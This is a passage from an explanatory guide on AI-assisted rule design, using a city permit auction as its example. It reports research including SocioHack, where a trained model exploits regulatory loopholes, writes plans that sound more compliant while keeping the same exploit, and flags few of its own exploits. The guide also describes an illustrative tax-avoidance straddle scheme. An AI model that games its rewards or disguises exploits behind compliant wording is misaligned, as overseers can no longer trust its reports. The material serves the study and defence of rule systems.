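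Medi-Sim's providers follow fixed formulas. The researchers checked that these reproduce the direction of nine patterns from the literature on hospitals, but they did not calibrate the model to a real hospital. The formulas also only approximate strategic behaviour, so a provider may miss a more profitable response. A more important limit when searching for loopholes is that providers can use only the five channels. They can't open a separate clinic for profitable patients or persuade a neighbouring hospital to take the rest. The simulated taxpayers in the AI Economist faced the same kind of limit. Finding a response that nobody has programmed requires a less restricted adversary.

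### Using reinforcement learning to rediscover old loopholes

A language model can propose strategies in ordinary words, so nobody has to list them in advance. Liu, Mou and colleagues (not the Liu group that had language models write auction code) tested how well this works in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). SocioHack, their test bed, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, such as those on insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, where people exploited gaps that the authorities later closed or tried to close. The researchers removed the later amendments and used them as the answer key. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into invented worlds.

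The adversary was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. It received the text of the rules, a list of outcomes that earn or lose points, and an instruction to score highly. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. In each round it wrote six plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, worked out the consequences from fixed rules and calculated the points.

Plans that broke a constraint earned no reward. The others earned a base reward, which was higher if they beat the best score so far, plus an amount that depended on their rank among the round's six plans. Training then made the adversary more likely to write plans like the successful ones. After each round, the system turned successful exploits into new constraints, called patches, so the adversary had to find another way to score. Ten rounds produced 60 plans for each rule system.

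The researchers compared this with three searches that had the same budget but didn't retrain the model. One wrote all its plans in a single batch. Another was given the growing list of patches as it wrote new plans. The third was an evolutionary search, which combined and altered its best plans. *Recall* is the share of real amendments for which at least one plan exploited the gap that the amendment closed. *Precision* is the share of plans that matched any amendment.

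| Search | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Single batch | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolution | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Reinforcement learning came first on both measures, but more surprisingly, the untrained model recovered more than half of the amendments in a single batch of 60 attempts without any feedback. Its training data probably covered many of these reforms, since the regulations and their loopholes are public. On the planted loopholes, where that knowledge helps less, reinforcement learning recovered 52 percent in both sets. Evolution did about equally well in the realistic set, and both evolution and the single batch did better in the invented worlds, at around 60 percent. These results give a city good reason to run more than one kind of search. Training on the historical rules still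 seemed to generalize, since the best model trained that way beat models trained directly on the planted sets by more than 15 percentage points.

In one historical case, about airline tickets, a flight from A to C with a stop at B can cost less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller to B can buy the longer ticket and get off there. The adversary's plan recommended doing this, carrying only hand luggage because checked bags would go on to C, and leaving frequent-flyer numbers off these bookings. The judge matched this one plan to nine of the ten amendments.

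In the drug-patent case, the search found patches in the same order that US lawmakers and courts took up the problems. An American patent holder can delay a generic competitor's approval by 30 months by suing it, and companies once obtained several such delays in a row. The search's first patch limited them to one, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, and the Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. The search then proposed limits on switching patients to slightly altered drugs, which Congress has debated but not passed. The match may be partly luck, because Liu and colleagues say the search follows rewards, not history.

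### Patches that change only the wording

The patches worked less well than the searches. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five historical systems, the model kept finding loopholes after the scores had peaked. In the airline case, it found 65 loopholes and accumulated 54 constraints. Later plans often earned less and sounded more compliant but kept the same exploit. This happened because many patches banned the visible form of a strategy without blocking the mechanism behind it.

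Heavier penalties didn't solve this either. The researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the normal level, the model rediscovered most of the historical loopholes. This suggests that raising a fine is a poor substitute for changing what earns the reward, at least when participants can find a way to avoid the fine.

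Asking the adversary to review its own work was also inadequate, because it flagged as exploitative only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found. It was good at flagging plans that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but bad at flagging exploits that depended on a procedural ambiguity or on how two institutions interact. The proposer's own assurance that a rule has no loopholes is therefore weak evidence.

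### How far to trust the judge

Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a plan matched an amendment, so the recall figures depend on its judgments. To check them, Liu and colleagues drew 100 pairs of plans and amendments from all 32 historical systems. The model had labelled half of the pairs as matches. Two people labelled each pair without seeing the model's label. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The model's label agreed with the final label in 93 cases. About 50 would be expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

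In three of the seven errors, the judge credited a plan that only did what the amendment requires, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, it missed a plan that depended on something the amendment would remove without naming it. The 17 disagreements between the two people show that whether two strategies use "the same" loophole is sometimes a matter of opinion.

Eight people also checked the simulator's interpretation of 64 plans, with two labels for each plan. They accepted the recorded actions as reasonable in 90 percent of the labels. The researchers then tested whether the adversary might have learned the simulator's quirks instead of the rules' weaknesses. They showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 53.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because training can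 exploit a quirk that the model cannot recognise when asked.

Liu and colleagues describe SocioHack as a controlled stand-in for real institutions and don't claim to measure economic damage. The answer key contains only gaps that somebody noticed, so a plan that matches no amendment could exploit a real gap that everyone missed, or it could be unworkable. In the historical systems, 12.8 percent of the distinct plans from reinforcement learning matched no amendment, and only an AI judge rated their feasibility. The researchers call such plans hypotheses and say that experts must verify them before anyone acts on them, and the tax studies show how much work that verification takes.

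### Checking tax strategies with an expert

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 known strategies for reducing US taxes. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The IRS deliberately omits the details needed to use them, so tax lawyers had to reconstruct each strategy as a set of legal texts, background facts, goals and steps. Each strategy took at least nine hours of expert time, for a total of at least 324 hours.

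The researchers first tested whether language models could recognise a strategy that fails. They changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer meet all its goals, then asked the models whether the goals were still achievable under two standards. A strategy is *viable* if it has enough legal support that the taxpayer might avoid penalties, and *correct* if it would hold up in court. An expert would accept none of the altered strategies under either standard. OpenAI's o3 called 12 of them viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 20. No model called any of them correct, but the researchers had kept revising the altered steps until no model did, so this result doesn't show how the models would judge a fresh set.

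The next task was to fill in a missing step, given the rest of the strategy. The best result exactly matched only slightly more than half of the 144 steps.

In the hardest task, the models saw only the legal texts, the facts and the goals, and had to produce a whole strategy. An expert graded the answers from 0 to 3 and could give full marks to a working strategy even if it differed from the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks for 11 of 36 answers and averaged 1.47, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks for 7 and averaged 1.23. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. But the prompts supplied the relevant passages of law, already edited down, and a tax agency looking for unknown loopholes wouldn't know which passages to include.

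One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier example. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of financial positions in which one gains whatever the other loses. To illustrate the model's steps with invented percentages, suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund that holds a straddle with a loss of 100 on one side and a gain of 100 on the other. The fund sells the losing side first, and the taxpayer reports a loss of 90. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent. When the fund sells the winning side later in the same year, the taxpayer reports a gain of only 10. The fund has made nothing overall, but the taxpayer has a net loss of 80 to deduct from other income.

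The expert gave this strategy full marks. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* carries an extract from a later article in which the same researchers said the strategy was "probably a loser in court" and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the authorities. Even an expert's verdict depends on the standard applied, so a city should tell its reviewers whether to look for strategies that would survive a legal challenge or ones that somebody might try anyway. The second standard is safer for the permit sale, because a firm that loses in court two years later will have used the bay in the meantime.

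AI graders were a poor replacement for the expert. When three models graded the generated strategies, the rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude gave no zeros and graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did. An AI grader had matched a human much better, at 0.89, when grading single missing steps. It may therefore help to divide a suspected loophole into steps and have software check each one before an expert considers the whole, although Blair-Stanek and colleagues did not test this.

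### Searching, repairing and searching again

For the permit sale, a search for unintended incentives could go as follows.

1. *Vary the assumptions.* The checker takes each assumption in the proof and makes it false. To test for common owners, it lets every pair of firms change both bids at once. With whole-number bids from 0 to 10, there are six pairs and 120 alternative bids for each pair, in 14,641 combinations. That makes about 10.5 million comparisons, which a computer can still do quickly, and they would expose the owner who withholds a bid. The checker should also run both seasons together, allow side payments and let firms lease their permits to each other.
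2. *Let adversaries search.* A team separate from the proposer gives one or more AI systems the text of the rules and rewards them for a firm's profit. The team should use several search methods and ask people who know the delivery business to try as well.
3. *Have experts confirm.* If a strategy fits the model of the sale, the checker can run it through the sale software and measure the gain. The rest need a lawyer or an industry expert. The AI graders' record means that their low marks shouldn't be enough to discard a strategy.
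4. *Repair the mechanism.* The designers write down why the strategy pays before they write the new rule.
5. *Search again.* The team repeats the search on the repaired rule and measures every outcome in the brief, including those the repair was not meant to affect.

Suppose the city has chosen the set-aside, which reserves one permit for small firms. If the small firms bid their own values of 5 and 3, the winner pays 3. The adversary points out that the winner could lease its permit for 5.5 to the large firm that values a permit at 6. Both would gain, and a bay meant for small firms would serve a large one. Confirming this takes one line of arithmetic and a check that the rules don't prohibit leasing.

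A ban on leasing would leave the incentive in place, because the small firm could keep the permit and sell the large firm an "unloading service" at the same bay for the same 5.5. Both arrangements are profitable because the space is worth more to the large firm. A better fix would be to restrict the bay to goods going to or from a small firm and have wardens check. The next search should focus on the definition of a small firm, since a large one might set up a subsidiary or buy a small competitor.

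The team should keep confirmed loopholes confidential until it has fixed them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies and shared the full set with researchers at the tax agency.

An empty search doesn't prove that a rule is sound. How much it says depends on how good the search is at finding loopholes that exist, and the city can estimate this by planting some. Suppose the search finds 60 percent of the planted loopholes, and the council initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rule contains one. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to:

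(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 percent

A second search that finds nothing would reduce the estimate to about 14 percent, but only if the two searches tend to miss different loopholes. Two searches with the same model probably miss many of the same ones. The estimate also assumes that the real loophole is no harder to find than the planted ones, which may be optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

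An exhaustive search can prove more, but only about the cases it covers. If the 10.5 million comparisons show no gain for any pair of firms, no pair can profit by changing its bids together when there are exactly four firms and bids are whole numbers up to 10. The result does not cover leases or three firms acting together. A search before approval also cannot draw on what firms will learn from years of bidding for real money, as traders did in the electricity market discussed under "Changing the rules after approval". The report to the council should therefore list the assumptions the checker varied, the methods and number of attempts, the share of planted loopholes found, and the strategies that nobody tested.

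## Checking that people can understand the rules

A rule can pass every proof and search and still work badly if participants don't realise that honesty is safe. Suppose the firm that values a permit at 6 wrongly assumes that winners pay what they bid, so it bids 4.5 to leave itself a profit. Under the highest-losing-bid rule, it misses out on a permit it could have bought for 5. The permit goes to the firm that values it at 5, and the city collects 9 instead of 10.

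### What people need to know

There are three separate things to understand about a rule:

- *What the rule does*: who gets a permit, and at what price, for any set of bids.
- *Why honesty is safe*: why no false bid could serve a firm better.
- *What follows for society*: how much the city earns, who ends up with the permits and who goes without.

Participants have to decide what to bid, so they need to know what the rule does and why it is safe to bid honestly. Approvers, such as council members, need to know this too, and they also need to judge whether the revenue forecast is realistic. The forecast usually assumes honest bids, so they can't judge it without knowing whether honest bidding is safe.

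People can read a rule's code (see "Generating candidate rules") without understanding its effects. The participatory-budgeting formula written by a language model fits on one line, and anyone with a calculator can use it to rank two projects. But reading the formula doesn't show whether voters could gain by withholding approval, and researchers had to run it on hundreds of real votes to learn how fairly it treats groups of voters. Readers can even misjudge what code does. Someone could read every line of the permit sale's software and not notice that it sorts bids as text, which puts 10 below 3.

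### People misreport even when honesty is safe

The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors in the United States to hospital training posts, uses a procedure called *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant ranks the hospitals, and the procedure first sends their application to their top choice. Each hospital provisionally holds the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who go on to their next choices. A hospital can still drop someone if a better applicant arrives later. Applicants therefore lose nothing by trying for a popular hospital first, and their best strategy is to rank the hospitals honestly.

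A 2018 study of the programme by Alex Rees-Jones, cited in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), found that a nontrivial fraction of applicants submitted rankings that didn't fit their apparent preferences, although the stakes were high and the procedure was well known. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, list several more field studies and laboratory experiments in which people misreported their preferences under strategy-proof rules. They suspect that many people mistake deferred acceptance for an ordinary job hunt, where time spent on a long shot can lose you a job you would otherwise have got. Similarly, people may treat a sealed-bid auction as haggling, where a low offer brings down the price.

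Telling people that honesty is best reduces misreporting but doesn't end it. The matching programme used to introduce a video for applicants by saying that research on its algorithm was the basis for a Nobel Prize, and then asked them to rank hospitals in their true order of preference. Applicants have some reason to be wary of such appeals to authority. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, notes that Google's advertising materials once appeared to imply that its auction for online ads was strategy-proof when it was not.

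### Making the safe choice obvious

Li's remedy is to change how participants make their choices. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if it passes the following test against every alternative, at the first point where the two call for different actions:

best possible outcome of the alternative ≤ worst possible outcome of the strategy

A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

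The city could meet this standard by selling its permits with a rising price. The price starts at 0, and each firm either stays in or quits for good. The sale stops as soon as two firms remain, and each pays the current price. The firm that values a permit at 3 quits at 3, and the firm that values one at 5 quits at 5. The other two get permits for 5, as they would with honest sealed bids.

When the price is 4, the firm that values a permit at 6 gets 0 for certain if it quits. If it stays and plans to quit at 6, it gets at least 0 and might win at a profit. Once the price has passed 6, staying can only give it 0 or a loss. The firm therefore never has to think about what the others will do.

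With sealed bids, the same firm might compare an honest bid of 6 with a false bid of 7. The bid of 7 could win at a price of 1 and gain 5, while the bid of 6 could lose and gain nothing. The best outcome of the false bid is better than the worst outcome of the honest one, so honest bidding fails Li's test. Honest bidding is still the best strategy, but to see this the firm has to reason case by case and notice that whenever a bid of 7 wins at a price of 1, a bid of 6 does too. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones that someone who can't reason case by case would recognise as best.

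Firms also don't have to trust the city as much with a rising price. In a sealed sale, a dishonest official could read the bids and invent a losing bid of 5.9, which would raise the price from 5 to 5.9 and cost the firm that bid 6 almost all its gain. With a rising price, the official could still keep a fake bidder in the sale, but wouldn't know when the real firms planned to quit and might be left with an unsold permit. The firms' best plan would stay the same.

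However, the new format doesn't stop an owner of two firms from holding back. Suppose one owner controls the firms that value a permit at 10 and 6. When the fourth firm quits at 3, the owner can end the sale by withdrawing the firm with the value of 6, and make a profit of 7 instead of 6. Holding back is easier than with sealed bids if the city announces how many firms remain, so it would be safer to keep that number secret.

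### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups bid for a money prize in sealed auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid, and half bid in auctions with a rising price. After ten rounds, each group played ten more with a random surcharge of up to $3 on the price, so that nobody could rely on having seen the format before.

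In another task, four players took turns receiving one of four money prizes. Some submitted a ranked list in advance and a computer chose for them, while others picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came. The best list ranked the prizes by value.

| Task and measure | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or live picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, average error in the price | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
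| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, average error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, share of games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction errors are the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. They are large, given that an honest winner could expect a profit of only about $4. Practice helped in the ordinary sealed auction, but the errors in its last five rounds were still bigger than those in the first five rounds of the rising-price auction. A city that sells permits twice a year would need two and a half years to give firms five rounds of practice.

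Higher stakes didn't remove the problem. When Li had 404 more students play the prize game once for prizes twelve times as large, 40 percent of the games with lists ended in a wrong outcome, compared with 8 percent of the games with live picks. But most wrong lists cost only a few dollars, and firms with more at stake might take advice.

Passing Li's test doesn't make a rule simple in every respect. Li points out that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz passes it, because each question has one right answer, however hard it is to find.

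### Describing a rule so that its safety shows

A rising price requires all the firms to take part at the same time, which may be impractical, and some rules have no obviously strategy-proof version at all. Deferred acceptance has none except in special cases. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas therefore keep the rule as it is and change the description. The usual description of the permit sale would be:

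> The two highest bidders each get a permit and pay the highest losing bid.

Their approach, which they call a *menu description*, addresses one firm at a time:

> Your price is the second-highest bid among the other firms. If your bid is above that price, you get a permit and pay the price. Otherwise you get nothing and pay nothing.

This describes in words the kind of menu that GemNet generates (see "Generating candidate rules"). A firm can see in one step that its own bid can't change its price, and that an honest bid buys a permit exactly when the permit is worth more to the firm than the price. Every strategy-proof rule has a menu description, although some are too complicated to be useful.

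The researchers tested menu descriptions on 200 people recruited online. In one game, three players each voted for a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote won. In the menu description, players read that they could get either of the other two votes or any number in between, and would get whichever was closest to their own vote. For example, if the others vote for 2 and 4 and you prefer 5, voting honestly gets you 4, which is the closest you can get to 5.

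Players who read the usual description voted honestly 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who read the menu description. The share who voted honestly in all ten rounds was 26 percent with the usual description and 52 percent with the menu description. But the menu description was harder to follow. Only 68 of its 100 readers answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, compared with 88 of the 100 who read the usual one. Those 68 voted honestly 87 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the other 32. Among readers of the usual description, those who got every question right at the first attempt voted honestly about as often as the rest.

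In a second-price auction, players bid about as honestly with the menu description as with the usual one. They bid within 10 cents of their value 34 percent of the time with the menu and 37 percent with the usual description. The menu description told players that their "price to win" was the highest bid among the other players, but 18 of its 100 readers said they would pay their own bid, compared with 8 readers of the usual description. The city would be wise to add "You do not pay your own bid" to its description, although this experiment did not test that sentence.

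In a larger experiment on deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, taught 542 people about the procedure in several ways. Many learned to calculate its outcomes correctly, but this didn't ensure they understood that an honest ranking was safe. Average scores on a test of that point ranged from 54 to 71 percent, depending on the explanation. The most effective explanation left out the mechanics. People were told only that the other participants' rankings determine which places they can get, and that they receive whichever of those places they ranked highest. The average effect on behaviour was small, but people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test ranked honestly at very high rates.

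Menu descriptions also hide information that approvers need. A council member who reads "your price is the second-highest bid among the other firms" can't easily see why exactly two firms will win. The usual description makes that clear but hides why honest bidding is safe. For deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas prove that no description in a broad class of simple ones can make both points clear. The city should therefore give firms the menu description and give the council both descriptions and a table of likely results.

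### How the presentation of rules affects AI bidders

Firms may soon leave their bidding to AI agents, which can also misunderstand a rule. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which they chose because these models could follow the instructions but still made mistakes. Three AI bidders competed for one item. Each was given a random value for it between $0 and $49, and the winner paid the second-highest bid.

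With sealed bids, all four models bid too little on average. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. A rising price reduced the average shortfall from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini and from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude. The bidders weren't told when others quit, so the improvement didn't come from extra information about their rivals.

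The researchers then kept the sealed bids and changed only the text. The table shows the average absolute difference between bid and value.

| Change to the text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| States that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Sets out what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Asks the bidder to consider the worst case | $3.24 | $3.07 |
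| Uses a "price to win" menu description | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Stating a useful fact about the rule worked better than asking for more thought. But the two improvements are only suggestive, because they fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing 20 texts.

Deferred acceptance produced a similar pattern. Four AI students ranked four schools and put an average of 4.2 percent of the school pairs in the wrong order. A short statement that a rejection only moves you on to your next choice cut this to 0.2 percent. The researchers also asked the students about one school at a time, and Claude still got 16 of 194 answers wrong, but these answers aren't comparable with complete rankings.

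Each bidder also wrote a short plan before it bid, but the plans were a poor guide to whether a text had helped. Bids improved when the text explained that the bid doesn't set the price, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. When the text included a request for the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2 to 43 percent, but bids barely changed. An agent's articulate explanation is therefore weak evidence that it will bid well.

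More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, already bid within a few cents of their values on average, so there was almost no error for most of the texts to reduce. But the menu description raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, the model wrongly assumed that winners pay their own bids, then correctly worked out the best bid for that kind of auction. Some human readers of a menu description had made the same mistake about the price.

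A city can use these experiments to learn how particular AI agents respond to its wording, which matters if firms use such agents. It can also use them to find confusing phrases with little effort before asking anyone to read the text. But the experiments can't show how well people will understand a rule. The models in the main test bid too low, whereas people in earlier experiments with the same kind of auction tended to bid too high, so a text that corrects one error could easily make the other worse.

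### A comprehension test

A test for the permit sale should cover what people will have to do with the rule. These four tasks do that for the highest-losing-bid rule.

| Task | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an outcome in an unseen case | Four firms bid 9, 7, 4 and 2. Who wins, and at what price? What if the top bid had been 12? | The top two bidders win and pay 4. Nothing changes with a bid of 12. |
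| Find the best action | A permit is worth 6 to you, and you don't know the other bids. What should you bid? | 6 |
| Explain a loss | A permit is worth 5 to you. You bid 5 and lose, and the winners pay 5. Should you have bid 6.5? | No. The bid of 6 would have lost instead, so you would have paid 6. |
| Spot a planted error | A summary states that a reserve price of 6 raises 18 a year and sells all four permits. What is wrong? | Only three permits sell, because in the quiet season only one firm values a permit at 6 or more. |

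Participants will probably find the question about a loss the hardest. The losing firm sees that the winners paid exactly what a permit is worth to it, and it may conclude that it could have bought one at that price by bidding higher. If so, it will overbid in the next sale.

The planted error is mainly for approvers, because they have to work out a consequence of the rule to find it. If an AI system wrote the summary, reviewers may also miss the error because they trust the system too much, as discussed under "Reviewing a proposal and deciding whether to approve it".

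The questions should use numbers that don't appear in the explanation, and the city should record people's first answers. It should also give the test to a few people who haven't been given the explanation, since some will guess correctly. With ten yes-or-no questions, someone guessing gets eight or more right about 5 percent of the time. Eighty percent seems a reasonable pass mark for the questions on honesty, given the threshold in the 2024 experiment, though that was for a different rule and test.

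People's mistakes show what to fix. If they predict outcomes correctly but choose bad bids, the explanation should make clearer why bidding honestly is safe. If they still can't predict outcomes after two or three rewrites of the explanation, the rule itself may be too complicated. If they explain the rule well but bid badly when real money is at stake, the city should give more weight to how they bid than to how well they explain the rule.

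The city should also compare scores between groups. If the large firms pass and the small ones fail, a rule that is fair on paper will favour the large ones in practice. Gonczarowski and colleagues quote a parent who complained that a complex school admissions system favours people with the time to figure it out.

### How much performance to give up for simplicity

If everyone bids honestly, selling the permits with a rising price doesn't change which firms win or what they pay. Other simple rules give worse results. For example, the city could offer the permits to the firms in random order at a fixed price of 5.5, and no firm would need to think about anyone else's bid. In the busy season, the right two firms would buy. In the quiet season, only one firm would, so the permits would be worth 24 to the winners over the year instead of 27.

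Li cites a limit on such losses. When participants want several items that can substitute for one another, and their values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof rule that achieves at least half the best possible expected value. Losing half would be too much for most cities, but that is the worst case, and the fixed price in the example loses only 11 percent.

VCG payments have the opposite problem, because they can be safer for participants but harder to explain. As described under "Finding unintended incentives", bidding honestly is still the best strategy for someone who owns both the firm that values a permit at 10 and the firm that values it at 6, provided the city treats the owner as one participant. But few people could work out what to bid from the textbook definition of a VCG payment.

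One reply is that a better description can make up for much of this. The owner's rivals bid 5 and 3, so the city could offer the owner a menu of one permit for 3 or both for 8. It could explain that the price of each permit is the rival bid it displaces, starting with the lowest. The owner can then see that its own bids don't affect these prices and that it would gain 8 from buying both permits but only 7 from buying one.

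The reply works best when the menu is short. If the city sold ten different bays and firms could bid on any combination, each firm's menu would have 1,023 prices. The evidence from people is also mixed, since a better description helped with voting but not in the auction. Changing the format in Li's experiment had larger effects than changing the description in the voting game, although the tasks differed. However, part of the gain from a rising price may come from the description. Gonczarowski and colleagues mention an experiment in which people submitted sealed bids but read that their bids would be used to run a rising-price auction, and this wording alone could lead more of them to bid honestly.

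The city should therefore use the rising price if all the firms can take part at once. If they can't, it should use sealed bids with the menu description and test the firms on it first. I'd choose VCG payments only if several owners control more than one firm and those owners can work out their own menus in the test. Li considers obvious strategy-proofness too strict a requirement when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the sale, but few sales of loading-bay permits meet both conditions.

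## Testing rules with the people who will live under them

A firm can understand the permit rules and still object to them. One way to find out what people will accept is to let them try two sets of rules, with real money at stake, and vote on which to keep. The votes can also train the proposer to search for rules people prefer instead of rules that score well on a formula.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an AI system to design a rule for sharing the returns on a joint investment. A majority of players preferred it to each rival rule the researchers tried. The players voted on rules they had just experienced, unlike in the votes on objectives described under "Deciding what the rules should achieve and what the AI may change".

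### The investment game

Four people play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule pays all of it back to the players. One player, chosen at random, is the head player and gets 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins a round, depending on the group.

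The researchers compared three familiar ways of dividing the fund. The table shows what each method would pay out if the head player put in all 10 of their coins and three tail players each put in 2 of their 4. The fund would then grow from 16 to 25.6 coins.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 |
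| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 10.24 | 5.12 |

All three rules have a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins but its contributor gets back only 0.4, so each player earns most by contributing nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins to a player for each coin contributed, which makes contributing worthwhile but widens the gap between rich and poor. The liberal egalitarian rule encouraged tail players to contribute more, but not head players in unequal groups. In the example, the head player gets back 10.24 coins for contributing 10, and would get only 8.8 if the tail players also contributed everything.

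A good rule therefore has to keep the richest player contributing while giving the other three enough to win their votes.

### Training a designer to win votes

The researchers could not train an AI system on live players, because it needs millions of games. They worked in a cycle instead:

1. *Collect games.* People played 4,809 pilot games of ten rounds under a variety of rules.
2. *Imitate the players.* The researchers trained neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next, given everyone's earlier contributions and payouts. A separate formula predicted the votes.
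3. *Train the designer.* Another neural network proposed how to divide the fund, and training adjusted it to win more votes from the imitation players.
4. *Hold elections.* New people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted.
5. *Repeat.* The new games improved the imitation players, and the designer trained again.

The pilot games had shown that the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they started with. The voting formula uses only that:

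chance of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (payout from A − payout from B)))

Each payout is the player's total from the fund over the game, divided by the player's coins per round. Suppose two rules pay a player equally, and the designer then adds one coin to the player's total under rule A. The chance of a vote for A rises from 50 to 53 percent for a head player with 10 coins a round, and from 50 to 67 percent for a tail player with 2. A designer seeking votes therefore has a strong reason to favour poorer players, even apart from their greater number.

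The designer trained for about 10 million simulated games against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among mixtures of the three familiar rules. The researchers limited the designer's input to the current round's coins and contributions, with no memory of earlier rounds, so that people could interpret the result.

In the real elections, each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares and then ten rounds under each of the two rules, in either order. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to learn them from experience. They then voted and played four more rounds for money. The chance that a group played those rounds under a given rule equalled that rule's share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. Sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and players earned up to £8.

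### How people voted

The AI's rule won a majority against every rival.

| Rival | Players | Share who voted for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The closest vote was against the liberal egalitarian rule, which the AI's rule beat by 951 votes to 793. An earlier version of the same study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), breaks that vote down by how many coins the tail players had and gives the vote shares predicted using the imitation players. The votes in its breakdown add up to 1,768, which would reduce the AI's share from 54.5 to 53.8 percent.

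| Coins per tail player | Real vote for the AI's rule | Simulated vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The AI's rule did worst where inequality was greatest. In the two most unequal settings combined, it got 47.4 percent of the vote, which is not reliably different from half. The simulation had predicted a narrow win in all five settings, but it was off by 8 points at one end of the table and 13 at the other. A city that relied on simulated voters would not have expected either the defeat or the landslide win.

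### What the rule did

The AI's rule follows the liberal egalitarian idea of paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Free riders therefore do badly whether they are rich or poor, and a poor player who contributes a large share of their coins does well.

To test whether the human data was necessary, the researchers trained a second designer on simulated "rational" players, who learned to maximise their own return. When starting coins were unequal, its rule ignored the head player and paid mainly the other three. Although this favoured three of the four voters, real head players quickly stopped contributing and the tail players ended up with less to share. When everyone started with the same coins, the two designs did about equally well. Data on real behaviour was therefore most valuable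 where players had unequal starting positions, as the four firms do.

For the last comparison, the researchers trained 61 former players to divide the fund by hand, round by round, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. These referees practised on the imitation players for up to an hour. Players did not know which referee was a person, and the researchers slowed the AI's decisions so that nobody would prefer it for its speed. The human referees were reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of a small endowment. They had played only a handful of practice games, but Koster and colleagues point out that they also had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing.

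### Starting from a random rule

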